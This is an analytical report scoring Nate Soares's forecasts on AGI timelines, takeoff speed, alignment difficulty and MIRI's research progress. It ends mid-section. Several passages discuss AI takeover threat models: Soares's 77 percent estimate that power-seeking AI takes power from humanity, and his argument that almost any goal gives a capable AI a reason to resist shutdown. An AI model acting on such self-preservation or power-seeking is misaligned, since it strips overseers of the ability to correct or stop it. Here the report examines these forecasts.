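# Nate Soares's predictions on AI timelines, alignment difficulty and lab behavior, 2014–2025

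## Soares's published claims and how they are scored

Nate Soares is a researcher and writer on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He was a software engineer at Google when he attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013. MIRI offered him a job soon afterwards, and by his own account on the discussion site LessWrong, he wrote a dozen papers in his first year as a research fellow, half of them as primary author. MIRI's *Our Team* page credits him with most of the institute's "agent foundations" agenda, mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. Krakovna (2015) announced in *MIRI's New Executive Director* on 11 May 2015 that Soares would take over the institute, and he started on 1 June. He led it for eight years, until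 Malo Bourgon, then chief operating officer, became chief executive and Soares moved to the new post of president, a change MIRI made official in June 2023. In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Between 2014 and 2025, Soares made many public claims about when general AI would arrive, how hard it would be to make safe, and how companies and governments would behave in the meantime. Enough time has passed to check some of them.

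Knowing about Soares's employer, MIRI, helps in reading his claims. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement*, a submission to a US Senate forum, says MIRI was founded in 2000 and describes its subject as the technical problem of making smarter-than-human AI safe. When Soares took charge, the research team had three people, with a fourth due in August. In 2023, MIRI announced a shift toward broad public communication and said that technical research was no longer its top priority (MIRI, 2023). Soares's early statements are mostly heavily qualified answers to people who already followed the field, while his later ones are much blunter warnings to the general public.

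Three terms recur in nearly all of Soares's published claims. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Definitions vary, so a forecast can be right under one and wrong under another. MIRI's *The Problem* sets a high bar, requiring AI general enough to do anything a human can do, whether in theoretical physics or in awkward social situations. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Soares described it to the political scientist Yascha Mounk as AI that is "better than the best human at every mental task". His version covers more tasks but requires a smaller margin over the best humans, so a system could in principle meet one definition and not the other.

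Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) instead refers to aligning such systems with "human interests", which may differ from the makers' intentions. Soares used to illustrate the difficulty with the example of diamonds. He said in 2015 that even with unlimited computing power, he would not know how to write a program that reliably pursued a goal as simple as producing as much diamond as possible.

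### Where the claims appear

The diamond remark comes from the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. On 11 June 2015, ten days into his new job, Soares spent three hours there answering more than thirty questions, and he held a similar session the following year. His answers are quick, candid and sometimes facetious. Asked what MIRI hoped to achieve within five years, he answered "FAI" (friendly AI) and pointed out that the question said "hope" and not "expect". Asked which uncertainties mattered most, he listed several, including whether there would be an arms race and how many more "AI winters", or slumps in funding and interest, were to come. He offered these as things he did not know, though someone looking for predictions could easily mistake them for forecasts.

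Soares writes as So8res on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, and some of his longer essays also appear on MIRI's blog. The essays vary a lot in how firmly they commit him to a claim. One post listed under his name on the blog opens with "Status: Vague, sorry." Another contains the prediction that if the world banned all frontier AI development except for a single project under tight international control, by far the most likely result would be that everyone dies. Nobody can score this conditional prediction until its condition is met, and no such project exists.

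MIRI's strategy updates are institutional documents, and they and the material around them mix several people's views. Interviews have firm dates. Greenberg (2025), for instance, released *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, a conversation with Soares, on 16 October 2025. But people speak less precisely than they write, and readers can mistake an interviewer's summary of the argument for the guest's. Interviews from 2026, such as the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), cannot add predictions to a record that ends in 2025, but they can help settle what Soares meant earlier.

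The remaining source, Soares's personal blog Minding Our Way, is a poor place to find old forecasts. Its best-known series, *Replacing Guilt*, began in April 2015 and aims to help people replace guilt with a better source of motivation. When the essays do discuss the future, their claims are hard to score. For example, *The value of a life* (Soares, 2015), a parable about villagers who pay tax to a dragon, says there may well come a day when humanity would tear apart a thousand suns to prevent one untimely death. This claim can't be scored because it has no date and "may well" is consistent with any outcome.

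The blog comes closest to a claim about AI in three posts on causal decision theory, which open with an apology that thoughts related to Soares's job had "leaked into the blog". Causal decision theory, the standard account of rational choice in economics, tells an agent to weigh only what its action will cause. *An introduction to Newcomblike problems* tests the theory with a near-perfect predictor that offers a choice between an opaque box alone and that box plus $1,000. The predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it foresaw that the player would take only that one. If *p* is the chance that the box is full, the causal theorist values one box at $1,000,000*p* and two boxes at $1,000,000*p* + $1,000, so takes both whatever *p* is, and gets $1,000. Soares argues that the mistake is to hold *p* fixed when it depends on how the player reasons. From this he predicts in *Newcomblike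 problems are the norm* that a sufficiently intelligent artificial system that used causal decision theory would rewrite itself to stop using it. The prediction is substantive, but it is conditional and undated, and if an actual system kept the theory, one could still say that it was not "sufficiently intelligent". None of these essays puts a date on any development in AI, so nothing in the blog can be scored.

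### Whose words count

Soares's own words, written or spoken under his name, count in full. This report labels colleagues' summaries of his views, collective estimates from MIRI, and anything he co-wrote, including the 2025 book. Co-authors are both committed to what they write together, but readers can't tell which of them would have put it the same way alone.

The labels matter partly because people at MIRI disagree. According to the institute's leadership announcement, Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon differ enough on which technical research is promising that the board gives each of them a separate budget for it. Soares has warned forum readers not to take posts on personal accounts for MIRI's official position, and an official MIRI position may likewise not be his own.

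In MIRI's question session of October 2016, Bourgon wrote that "AI scientists tend to be reasonable people" and that they can be expected to use alignment tools that clearly work. This forecast about how AI laboratories would behave could easily be misattributed to Soares, who ran the institute at the time and also answered questions in the session. Bourgon's answer even refers readers to comments by "Nate" elsewhere. It should not be scored for or against Soares.

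Soares's comments can also be misattributed because he often pastes a questioner's sentence at the top of his reply, and a plain-text listing drops the formatting that marks it as someone else's. One comment opens with a question about whether the returns on intelligence might be modest for a self-improving system near the human level. Soares replies, "Seems unlikely to me". Quoting only the first line would attribute to him a view he considered unlikely.

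Colleagues' paraphrases are more useful than that if read with care. A LessWrong page for Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) includes a first-person complaint that nobody seems to be working on the hard parts of alignment. The writer who reproduces it then suggests that a breakthrough may be less surprising under "Nate's models" than under Yudkowsky's. This colleague's hedged guess is evidence of how Soares came across to people who worked with him, but it does not commit him to any level of optimism.

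### The five verdicts

This report checks three things about every claim: what Soares claimed, by when, and what observation would have counted against it. It then gives the claim one of five verdicts, judged as of December 2026. The two claims below are invented examples, not statements by Soares. The first four rows use a specific claim: "By the end of 2030 a government will have fined an AI company at least $1 billion over a safety failure, and the company will have withdrawn the product."

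| Verdict | When it applies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Held | Everything in the claim came true in time | The fine and the withdrawal both come in 2029 |
| Partly held | The claim has separable parts, and only some came true | The fine comes in 2029, but the product stays on sale |
| Failed | The deadline passed, or contrary evidence arrived first | 2031 begins with neither |
| Not yet due | The deadline lies ahead, or the condition has not occurred | It is December 2026 and nothing has happened |
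| Too vague to score | No observation would have counted against the claim | "Governments will wake up to AI sooner or later, though probably not in time" |

The claim in the last row is too vague to score, although it seems to say more than the sharp claim and many people would agree with it. "Wake up" could mean a speech or a treaty, and "sooner or later" sets no deadline. If governments do nothing, the claim could still come true later. If they act, they may still have acted too late. If they act early and well, the word "probably" allows for that outcome. A verdict of "too vague" means that events cannot decide whether a claim is true, not that the claim is false or silly.

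Numerical scores would be better than labels, but most of Soares's claims can't be scored that way. The usual measure of a forecaster, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Someone who says 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Scoring a forecaster this way requires a probability and a clear event with a deadline, and dozens of such forecasts, because anybody can get one right by luck. Soares seldom supplies all of that. He put percentages on a chain of premises in his 2021 comments on a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He once gave a 90 percent interval of 5 to 80 years for the arrival of general AI, and added, "That is to say, I don't know." Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses one such interval in ten, so a single hit or miss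 would tell us very little.

Soares's gravest prediction, that superintelligence would kill everyone, can only be marked wrong or left open, because nobody would be alive to mark it correct if it came true.

### Does a general theory owe near-term predictions?

Some people count this shortage of gradable forecasts against a thinker. The fullest argument about it took place on LessWrong in 2022 and was mainly about Yudkowsky, not Soares. Yudkowsky had said AGI would probably come well before 2050. The estimate on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, later moved from 2052 to 2035, and Yudkowsky pointed out that it had moved toward his.

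Yudkowsky's critics were annoyed that he sneered at other people's forecasts while publishing so few of his own. Without dates and probabilities, they said, a person can make vague remarks and take credit for whatever happens next, and nobody can compare his record with anyone else's. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, pressed the point hardest. He argued that saying a method "doesn't work for forecasting" means little unless the critic names a method that works better and submits to the comparison. He thought Yudkowsky was mediocre at prediction and overconfident about it, though he didn't claim to be exceptional himself. Christiano recalled expecting, as early as 2013, that programs would beat the best human Go players within a few years. He also recalled that, while at OpenAI, he had given a chance of 25 percent or more to language models improving as much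 as they did simply by getting bigger. He conceded that these recollections should not persuade anyone by themselves.

Defenders argued that doubting one estimate on a very hard question is ordinary, and that a physicist can do it without a top forecasting record. Another commenter gave the example of a stock, which someone can correctly call overpriced without knowing when it will fall. The more interesting reply was that Yudkowsky's theory itself implies that near-term AI progress is hard to predict. If general intelligence arrives as an invention, with jumps along the way, then skill at predicting this year's systems is little evidence of skill at predicting general intelligence. Defenders added that most knowledge comes from fitting theories to past events, and that it would be perverse to discard it all because nobody registered it in advance.

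This argument has some merit, but it proves less than its supporters wanted. As one defender acknowledged, a theory that progress is jumpy still implies that, across fifty AI tasks over five years, forecasters should do badly and sudden leaps should be common. One or two bets would not settle much either. Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on one, which by Christiano's reckoning would yield one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky if he won and an eighth of a bit against him if he lost. These figures follow if one person gives an event a 16 percent chance and another gives it 8 percent. Its occurrence favors the first by a factor of two, or one bit, and its failure to occur favors the second by 92 to 84, or roughly an eighth of a bit.

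Soares mostly said that he did not know when advanced AI would arrive, so he has no obligation to name a year, provided he does not later claim to have predicted the timing. He was far more definite about other things. In the same forum answer as the 5-to-80-year interval, he wrote that he "fairly strongly" expected a fast takeoff, meaning that AI would go from roughly human-level to superintelligence in months or less. It seems fair for critics to ask what this prediction rules out, since a confident claim about how events will unfold should rule something out.

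## When general AI would arrive and how fast it would advance

### Wide intervals, 2015 to 2017

In June 2015, a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum asked Soares for his AI arrival timeline. He first replied "Eventually." He then gave a 90 percent interval of "maybe 5 to 80 years", assuming no global catastrophe came first. That interval runs from June 2020 to June 2095. The forecast would have been wrong if AGI had arrived before June 2020, which very few people expected and which did not happen. It was right if AGI already exists. Otherwise, it can't be judged until AGI arrives or the interval ends.

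Machine-learning researchers gave later dates. In 2016 Katja Grace, who ran a forecasting project inside MIRI, and several colleagues asked 352 of them when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) reports their pooled answers as a 10 percent chance by 2025 and a 50 percent chance by 2061. When the survey asked the similar-sounding question of when every occupation would be automated, the 50 percent date was more than seventy years later.

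Soares named no midpoint, so comparing his forecast with the researchers' requires an assumption. If he considered AGI equally likely to take half or twice as long as his central guess, his midpoint would be the geometric mean of his 5- and 80-year bounds, √(5 × 80) = 20 years, or 2035. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fitted to his interval, gives about a 20 percent chance of AGI by mid-2025 and 84 percent by 2061. Both probabilities are well above the researchers'. But Soares never gave such a distribution, so he deserves no credit for its midpoint.

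Sixteen months later his range was wider still. In a fundraising post of October 2016, he wrote that smarter-than-human AI "could be 15 years away, or 150 years" (2031 or 2166), citing Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. He gave no probability for either, so the claim is too vague to score. In the same passage he made a more testable prediction, which has held, that progress would probably accelerate as AI approached human ability. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in 2026 that AI development at Anthropic had sped up. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says his own earlier review largely confirmed METR's findings.

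By April 2017 MIRI's senior staff had moved their estimates earlier. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) lists several reasons, including the money and talent entering the field and the success of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The staff were struck that AlphaGo had needed no large conceptual advance. Existing techniques, given enough computing power, had met surprisingly few obstacles, so the staff inferred that other areas probably needed fewer breakthroughs than they had thought. Their pooled estimate still included a "medium-to-high probability" of there being no AGI by 2035.

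A colleague wrote the post, but according to a footnote, Soares is responsible for its ideas. The estimate, however, combines several people's views. It is too vague to score because "medium-to-high" could mean 40 percent or 80 percent, and at 40 percent neither outcome in 2035 would be much of a surprise. The reasoning about AlphaGo has held up well, since scaling up existing techniques advanced the field a lot after 2017.

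### An 85 percent chance by 2070

In 2021, Soares put the probability that advanced AI would be possible and affordable to build by 2070 at 85 percent. By advanced AI he meant a system that could outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as science, engineering or political strategy. The system would also make and carry out plans, and understand what it could gain from power over people. This was the first premise of a report Joe Carlsmith had written for Open Philanthropy, which put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent. Soares (2021) went through the report premise by premise in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* and estimated the risk at 77 percent, with the 85 percent as the first factor.

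Soares had six reasons, most of them about how the field looked from inside. He thought AI had plausibly come further since 1970 than it still had to go. Carlsmith replied that neuroscience had made good progress for fifty years but might still be less than halfway to brain emulation (copying a human brain in software), because the brain is so hard to understand.

Soares also recalled that skeptics in the mid-2000s could name things AI couldn't do, such as recognizing images or playing Go well. He said AI could now do nearly everything on their lists, and the barriers people still named were "intangibles". Carlsmith replied that people have more incentive to devise concrete tests once systems can do more. He added that AI still couldn't do a huge range of ordinary human work.

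Soares also argued from the history of invention that experts can point to specific technical hurdles when a technology is very far off, and that AI had left that stage a few years earlier. In his strongest reply, Carlsmith objected that naming a hurdle requires understanding. Engineers know enough about fast interstellar spacecraft to discuss fuel and materials, he said, but AI researchers understood so little that they might not recognize a hurdle if they met one. Soares had partly conceded the point by granting that the world might look much the same when a technology is only "a little far".

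His other reasons were more technical. Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, had estimated when AGI would arrive based on the computing power needed to train it. Soares thought her approach was too conservative, because he didn't expect human-level intelligence to need human-level computing power. Carlsmith pointed out that her model already allowed for better algorithms. Soares had also tried to adjust his beliefs until AI progress exceeded his expectations about as often as it fell short of them, and had ended up expecting a lot of progress.

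Soares wrote that all this left him in the "penultimate epistemic state". He knew of no project on the brink of AGI but wouldn't be shocked to hear of one. He thought the news might come in 2, 10 or 20 years (2023, 2031 or 2041). Carlsmith was comfortable with five years and thought two was "pushing it". AGI did not arrive in 2023, but this doesn't count against Soares because he had offered that date only as a possibility, and his remark is too vague to score.

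The 85 percent forecast is not yet due, but whether it has already come true depends on whose definition applies. AI now does some mathematics better than anyone alive, and it makes and carries out plans, so Carlsmith's premise has arguably come true. Soares, however, had told readers that he would use his own concept of AI that can think long and deeply enough to reach "the Scary Stuff", such as designing lethal nanotechnology. No known system can do that. Soares summed up his position as "wanna bet?", and Carlsmith was open to it but wanted to settle his own view first. It's a pity they didn't bet, because they would have had to agree on a definition.

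### Programming and theorem proving

Soares made his most testable claim about timing in an aside in the same comments. He said that good computer programming and good theorem proving, which someone might name as remaining barriers, were "a hair's breadth away from full AGI already". Carlsmith questioned the general argument. According to a summary by Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, Soares then conceded that he had exaggerated slightly, but said he would still say of certain brands of theorem proving that "this comes just before the end".

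AI has become good at proving theorems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). AI also writes most of the leading labs' code.

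There is less evidence of full AGI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he still maintains that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

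Soares's claim has failed if it means that nobody could build a machine this good at proofs without building nearly everything else a mind needs. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that six recent models fell short of the standard Epoch sets for its staff. Carlsmith had identified this weakness in 2021, when he noted that Soares seemed to expect the automation of human mental work to come "all at once". He offered an alternative from Cotra's work, in which AI masters short tasks substantially before long ones.

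The other reading is about dates. Soares's concession supports it, since "just before the end" describes an order of events. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. If that was good theorem proving, seventeen months have passed without AGI, which is rather long for "just before". If the Riemann proof is what counts, only about two weeks have passed. On this reading, the claim's deadline has not passed, and allowing three more years would be generous. But Soares never specified which kinds of theorem proving he meant, so a defender could still say in 2030 that the right kind had yet to appear.

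### Once AI speeds up AI research

Bensinger also summarizes Soares as thinking that by the time AI can contribute significantly to AI progress, "you're squarely in the endgame", the last stretch before humanity either controls these systems or loses to them. Help from AI might determine whether that stretch lasts three months or three years, but Soares thought this mattered much less than how well prepared people were at the start. The wording comes from Bensinger, his colleague, and the two durations look more like illustrations than limits.

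They still imply dates. If AI's contribution became significant on 1 January 2026, the three months ended in March 2026 and the three years will end in December 2028. If it became significant only at the end of 2026, the dates are March 2027 and December 2029. March 2026 has passed without anything that would count as an ending.

METR's report convinced many people that time is short. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected their revised forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all mental tasks by the end of 2027. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said that without a slowdown he sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute,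 told Reed that he expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years.

Tadepalli thinks people are changing their views too quickly. He argues that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, so people who expect progress to stall in other fields have no reason to change their minds. A superhuman AI researcher might still need data from the rest of the world to master other work. If so, AI could contribute a great deal to AI progress for years without any endgame, and Soares's claim would be wrong. It is too early to judge the claim, but it will have failed if AI is doing much of the research by 2030 and nothing decisive appears close.

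### A fast takeoff and a singleton

In 2015 Soares was much more confident about how fast AI would advance in its last stage than about when that would happen. He thought it would be hard, though not impossible, to build a system that was better than humans at designing AI, and had access to its own software and new hardware, without it rapidly improving itself. He described three ways that rapid self-improvement might not happen. Hardware might strongly limit the best systems, every operator might remove every incentive to self-improve, or the first such AI might be strong enough to prevent all intelligence explosions and built not to undergo one itself. He considered the first two unlikely and the third hard to achieve.

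Soares mentioned a recent dinner at which AI scientists, some of them very skeptical about long-term safety, all said they expected a fast takeoff. This puzzled him because a survey by the philosopher Nick Bostrom had found that only a minority held that view. A reader suggested that the first guest to speak may have been someone the others respected.

His remark that hardware "currently doesn't look like the bottleneck" has held up less well. Tadepalli names computing power for experiments as a likely driver of the recent acceleration, so a shortage of it could also limit progress. Soares himself now treats chips as the place to stop AI. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that when asked what he would fund with an unlimited budget, he answered, "I would buy the chip supply chain". He could consistently believe that humans need vast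 numbers of chips to build AGI and that AGI, once built, would need few more. But the first of his three exceptions looks more plausible today than he allowed.

Soares's takeoff forecast cannot be tested yet. He was wary of the phrase "the human level" and accepted it only in the broad sense of human generality, the ability to turn one's mind to almost anything. Epoch's results suggest that AI still lacks some of this generality, so the takeoff he had in mind has not begun. Several years of fully general AI without superintelligence would count against his forecast.

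He also thought it "pretty likely" that the world would end up with a singleton, a single system or group in control. Rivals could coexist only if many systems stayed at about the same level for a long time. He thought this was more likely if developers open-sourced the early designs and progress was so slow that everyone moved in lockstep. But he took history as evidence against this outcome, because better ways of doing things tend to take over, as farming did from hunting and gathering.

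The leading companies were very close together in late 2026. Artificial Analysis (October 2026), an independent tester, put a Google model first on its index in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) placed a newer Google model third, behind one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. This seems to count against the singleton forecast, but that forecast depends heavily on the takeoff forecast. If a rival is three months behind, the leader finishes before the rival starts in a one-month takeoff, but the rival is in contention throughout a two-year one. The singleton forecast is also not yet due.

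### Dates in the 2025 book and interviews

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, but it gives no date for its arrival. In a passage quoted in a book review, Soares and Yudkowsky write that they don't know "whether we have ten years left". A page on the book's website, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, says that exact timing is hard to predict. It gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years.

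The page also lists forecasts that proved too slow. The Metaculus community's date for general AI moved from 2049 to 2037 to 2033 in two years. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that nobody knows the date and that humanity should act soon. But repeated errors in the same direction are informative, and a forecaster could correct for them by naming an earlier year. Soares and Yudkowsky chose not to, and their statements on timing are too vague to score.

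Soares's interviews that year were more urgent but no more precise about timing. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), in *The Atlantic*, quotes him as saying "We've run out of time" to put adequate technical safeguards in place. *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (Kaste, 2025), from NPR, also reports his warning that time is running out, but neither piece gives a year.

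According to Gioino, Soares said on a podcast in 2026 that he still has the retirement account he opened at Google but hasn't contributed to it "for a decade". This shows that he is sincere, but it is hardly a forecast, since someone who expects a catastrophe before old age might expect it in ten years or in thirty.

The podcast's host then asked whether he thought there was a more than 50 percent chance that humans would be gone in ten years. Soares replied, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade". He said this after 2025, so it can't be counted with the earlier claims, but its deadline is about October 2036 and it is firmer than anything in the book.

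Some of the people building AI now give earlier dates for AGI than Soares ever committed to. *"It's Soon"* (Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, expects it within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. His co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at a provisional 65 percent, according to *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026). Others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. If AGI arrives in 2040, it will come 25 years after Soares's forum answer, well inside his interval, and about fourteen years after the theorem proving that was expected to come just before it.

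## How hard it would be to align AI

### Forecasts of MIRI's own progress

Soares put numbers and deadlines on several forecasts about alignment, and those whose deadlines have passed concern MIRI's own research. For 2015, 2016 and 2017, he predicted how much progress MIRI would make in five areas, on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). Each score reflects the biggest result of the year, so ten modest results count no more than one. The table gives his prediction and the eventual grade, with figures from MIRI's 2017 strategy update and MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018).

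| Area | Problem it addresses | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | Reasoning about unproved mathematical facts, and learning about a world one is part of | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 |
| Decision theory | Working out what would follow from each possible choice | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Vingean reflection | Trusting a successor smarter than oneself | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 |
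| Error tolerance | Limiting the harm a flawed AI can do | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| Value specification | Giving an AI the goals people want it to have | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 |

Five of the ten forecasts for 2015 and 2016 were exactly right, and the average error was 1.0. For 2017, three of five were right and the average error was 0.8. Across 2016 and 2017, Soares's forecasts were less accurate than repeating each area's grade from the year before, with an average error of 1.0 compared with 0.7. MIRI cautioned that three "limited" scores do not equal one "modest" score, so these averages are only a rough guide.

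All three of Soares's overestimates were in error tolerance and value specification, the areas closest to what most people would call making AI safe. Neither area scored above 2 in any year. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) attributed the shortfall partly to the work being preliminary and partly to the time researchers had spent writing up results. Bourgon's *2015 in review* (2016) had suggested another explanation, that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction or shutdown, might be less tractable than MIRI had thought. If Bourgon was right, the overestimates are weak evidence for Soares's view that alignment is hard.

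Soares made the predictions for 2015, 2016 and 2017, and he and his colleague Scott Garrabrant graded the results. Garrabrant took over the forecasting for 2018. Soares first published his 2015 predictions alongside the results, in a MIRI strategy update of August 2016, and revealed his 2016 predictions in the same update, more than halfway through the year. Only the 2017 predictions were public early on. MIRI later merged three of the areas into one, where the 2016 prediction appears to be off by a single point. The errors in the three separate areas were 3, 2 and 1 points, in opposite directions, as MIRI itself pointed out.

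Outsiders graded some of the same work more harshly. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had twelve anonymous reviewers assess three MIRI papers. Two of the papers covered the pair of methods for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims behind MIRI's top grade for 2015. One reviewer was "not extremely impressed". In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed that neither paper was compelling alone, but said that trying to combine them had led to a much better result, logical induction. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered that result important. A reader of MIRI's October 2016 fundraising post, who found the reviews worrying, lost an even-odds bet of $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favorable.

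Eight of Soares's fifteen forecasts were right, but the forecasts measure how well he knew his own institute. MIRI could make good progress for a year and still leave alignment almost entirely unsolved.

### Larger research bets, 2015 to 2020

In 2015 Soares also set MIRI the "very ambitious" benchmark of developing a fully naturalized AIXI by 2020. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that has unlimited computing power, weighs every computable explanation of what it observes, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI stands outside the world it reasons about, whereas a naturalized version would be part of that world, smaller than it, and able to reason about itself.

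MIRI missed the benchmark. In December 2020 it was still introducing new frameworks for describing agents of this kind. But Soares had presented the benchmark as a target and called it ambitious, so it is better evidence of his hopes for the theory than of his expectations.

Soares predicted in the October 2016 fundraising post that the first general AI systems were unlikely to be "alignable" unless researchers had a fairly principled understanding of how those systems reason. He called a design "alignable" if people could align it with further work. The prediction can't be tested yet because no system is general enough.

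Judging by the field's recent history, one of the reviewers doubted that anyone would gain a principled understanding of practical AI systems. Soares replied that he didn't think they disagreed about that. He thought they disagreed about how hard alignment would be without such understanding, and perhaps about whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. In MIRI's question session (2016) the following month, he said he had an important disagreement with Paul Christiano about alignment's difficulty.

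In 2017 MIRI tried to change which kind of AI came first by starting a program to find new foundations for AI. These would be an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains today's neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their internal numbers to reduce error. MIRI hoped to build systems whose thinking people could follow from the start, and it kept most of the work secret. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, which Soares wrote with colleagues and endorsed, said that "none of us expect this research to die soon" and that some of them hoped it might open a way to attack all the basic alignment problems.

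Two years later, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort (MIRI 2020). He didn't know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself. The 2018 remark is too vague to score because "soon" has no date, but MIRI's bet on basic research failed. Soares had thought such research could steer the field toward more understandable AI, and the leading systems of 2026 still come from gradient descent.

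### The 77 percent estimate

Carlsmith's report came out in April 2021, four months after Soares announced that failure. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2070 by multiplying three probabilities. He put the chance of advanced AI arriving by then at 85 percent. If it did, he thought it 95 percent likely that a version that doesn't seek power against people's wishes would be much harder to build than one that does but still looks attractive enough to deploy. If both held, he thought it 95 percent likely that the deployed systems would take power from humanity on a catastrophic scale. The product is about 77 percent, compared with Carlsmith's 5 percent.

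Without the timing factor, the figure is about 90 percent. It applies only to AI that arrives by 2070, and Soares said he would give much better odds if AI came later.

He blamed part of the gap on Carlsmith's method. He argued that someone who splits an argument into *n* steps and tries to look reasonably uncertain about each will give each about 50 percent, and so reach about 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. That comes to 12.5 percent for three steps and about 1.6 percent for six. Carlsmith had used both a three-step and a six-step version, and his 5 percent lies between those results. Soares thought that people should become much more confident at the later steps, because if the early ones come true, some common cause is probably at work. He then estimated the six steps himself, off the cuff, at 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent. These multiply to 69 percent, and he took the drop from 77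 as a sign that he had made the same mistake.

Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need many things to go wrong together. His example was being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. He said the skill is in working out how many separate claims an argument contains, and he thought three was close to the minimum here: AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. He also doubted that the difficulty of alignment has much to do with when AI arrives.

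Carlsmith has the stronger argument in this exchange. Reaching 5 percent in three steps requires an average probability of about 37 percent per step, while Soares's average was about 92 percent. That difference is too large to be explained by any rule about multiplying probabilities. The two men disagreed about the premises, above all about how much time people would have to work on the problem.

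Soares expected alignment to be too hard to finish between the first sufficiently capable AI and the moment someone deployed one, though not necessarily extraordinarily hard. He likened hoping it would be easy to saying "maybe my code won't have bugs". Carlsmith expected researchers to have years of work with increasingly capable systems, learning from real failures and getting more help from AI as they went. The date for the 77 percent estimate has not yet arrived.

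### The sharp left turn

On 15 June 2022, in *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicted that an AI would at some point become very good at tasks far outside its training, and that the training meant to keep it safe would not carry over. He called this the "sharp left turn".

Soares argues that an AI system can learn the same lessons about thinking accurately from very different tasks, so a system that improves at some of them tends to improve at the rest. No similar force, he says, pulls its goals toward the ones its makers want. Almost any goal also gives a capable system a reason to avoid being switched off, which works against training it to accept shutdown. His main illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, but when people became clever enough to understand this, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms to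 avoid having children.

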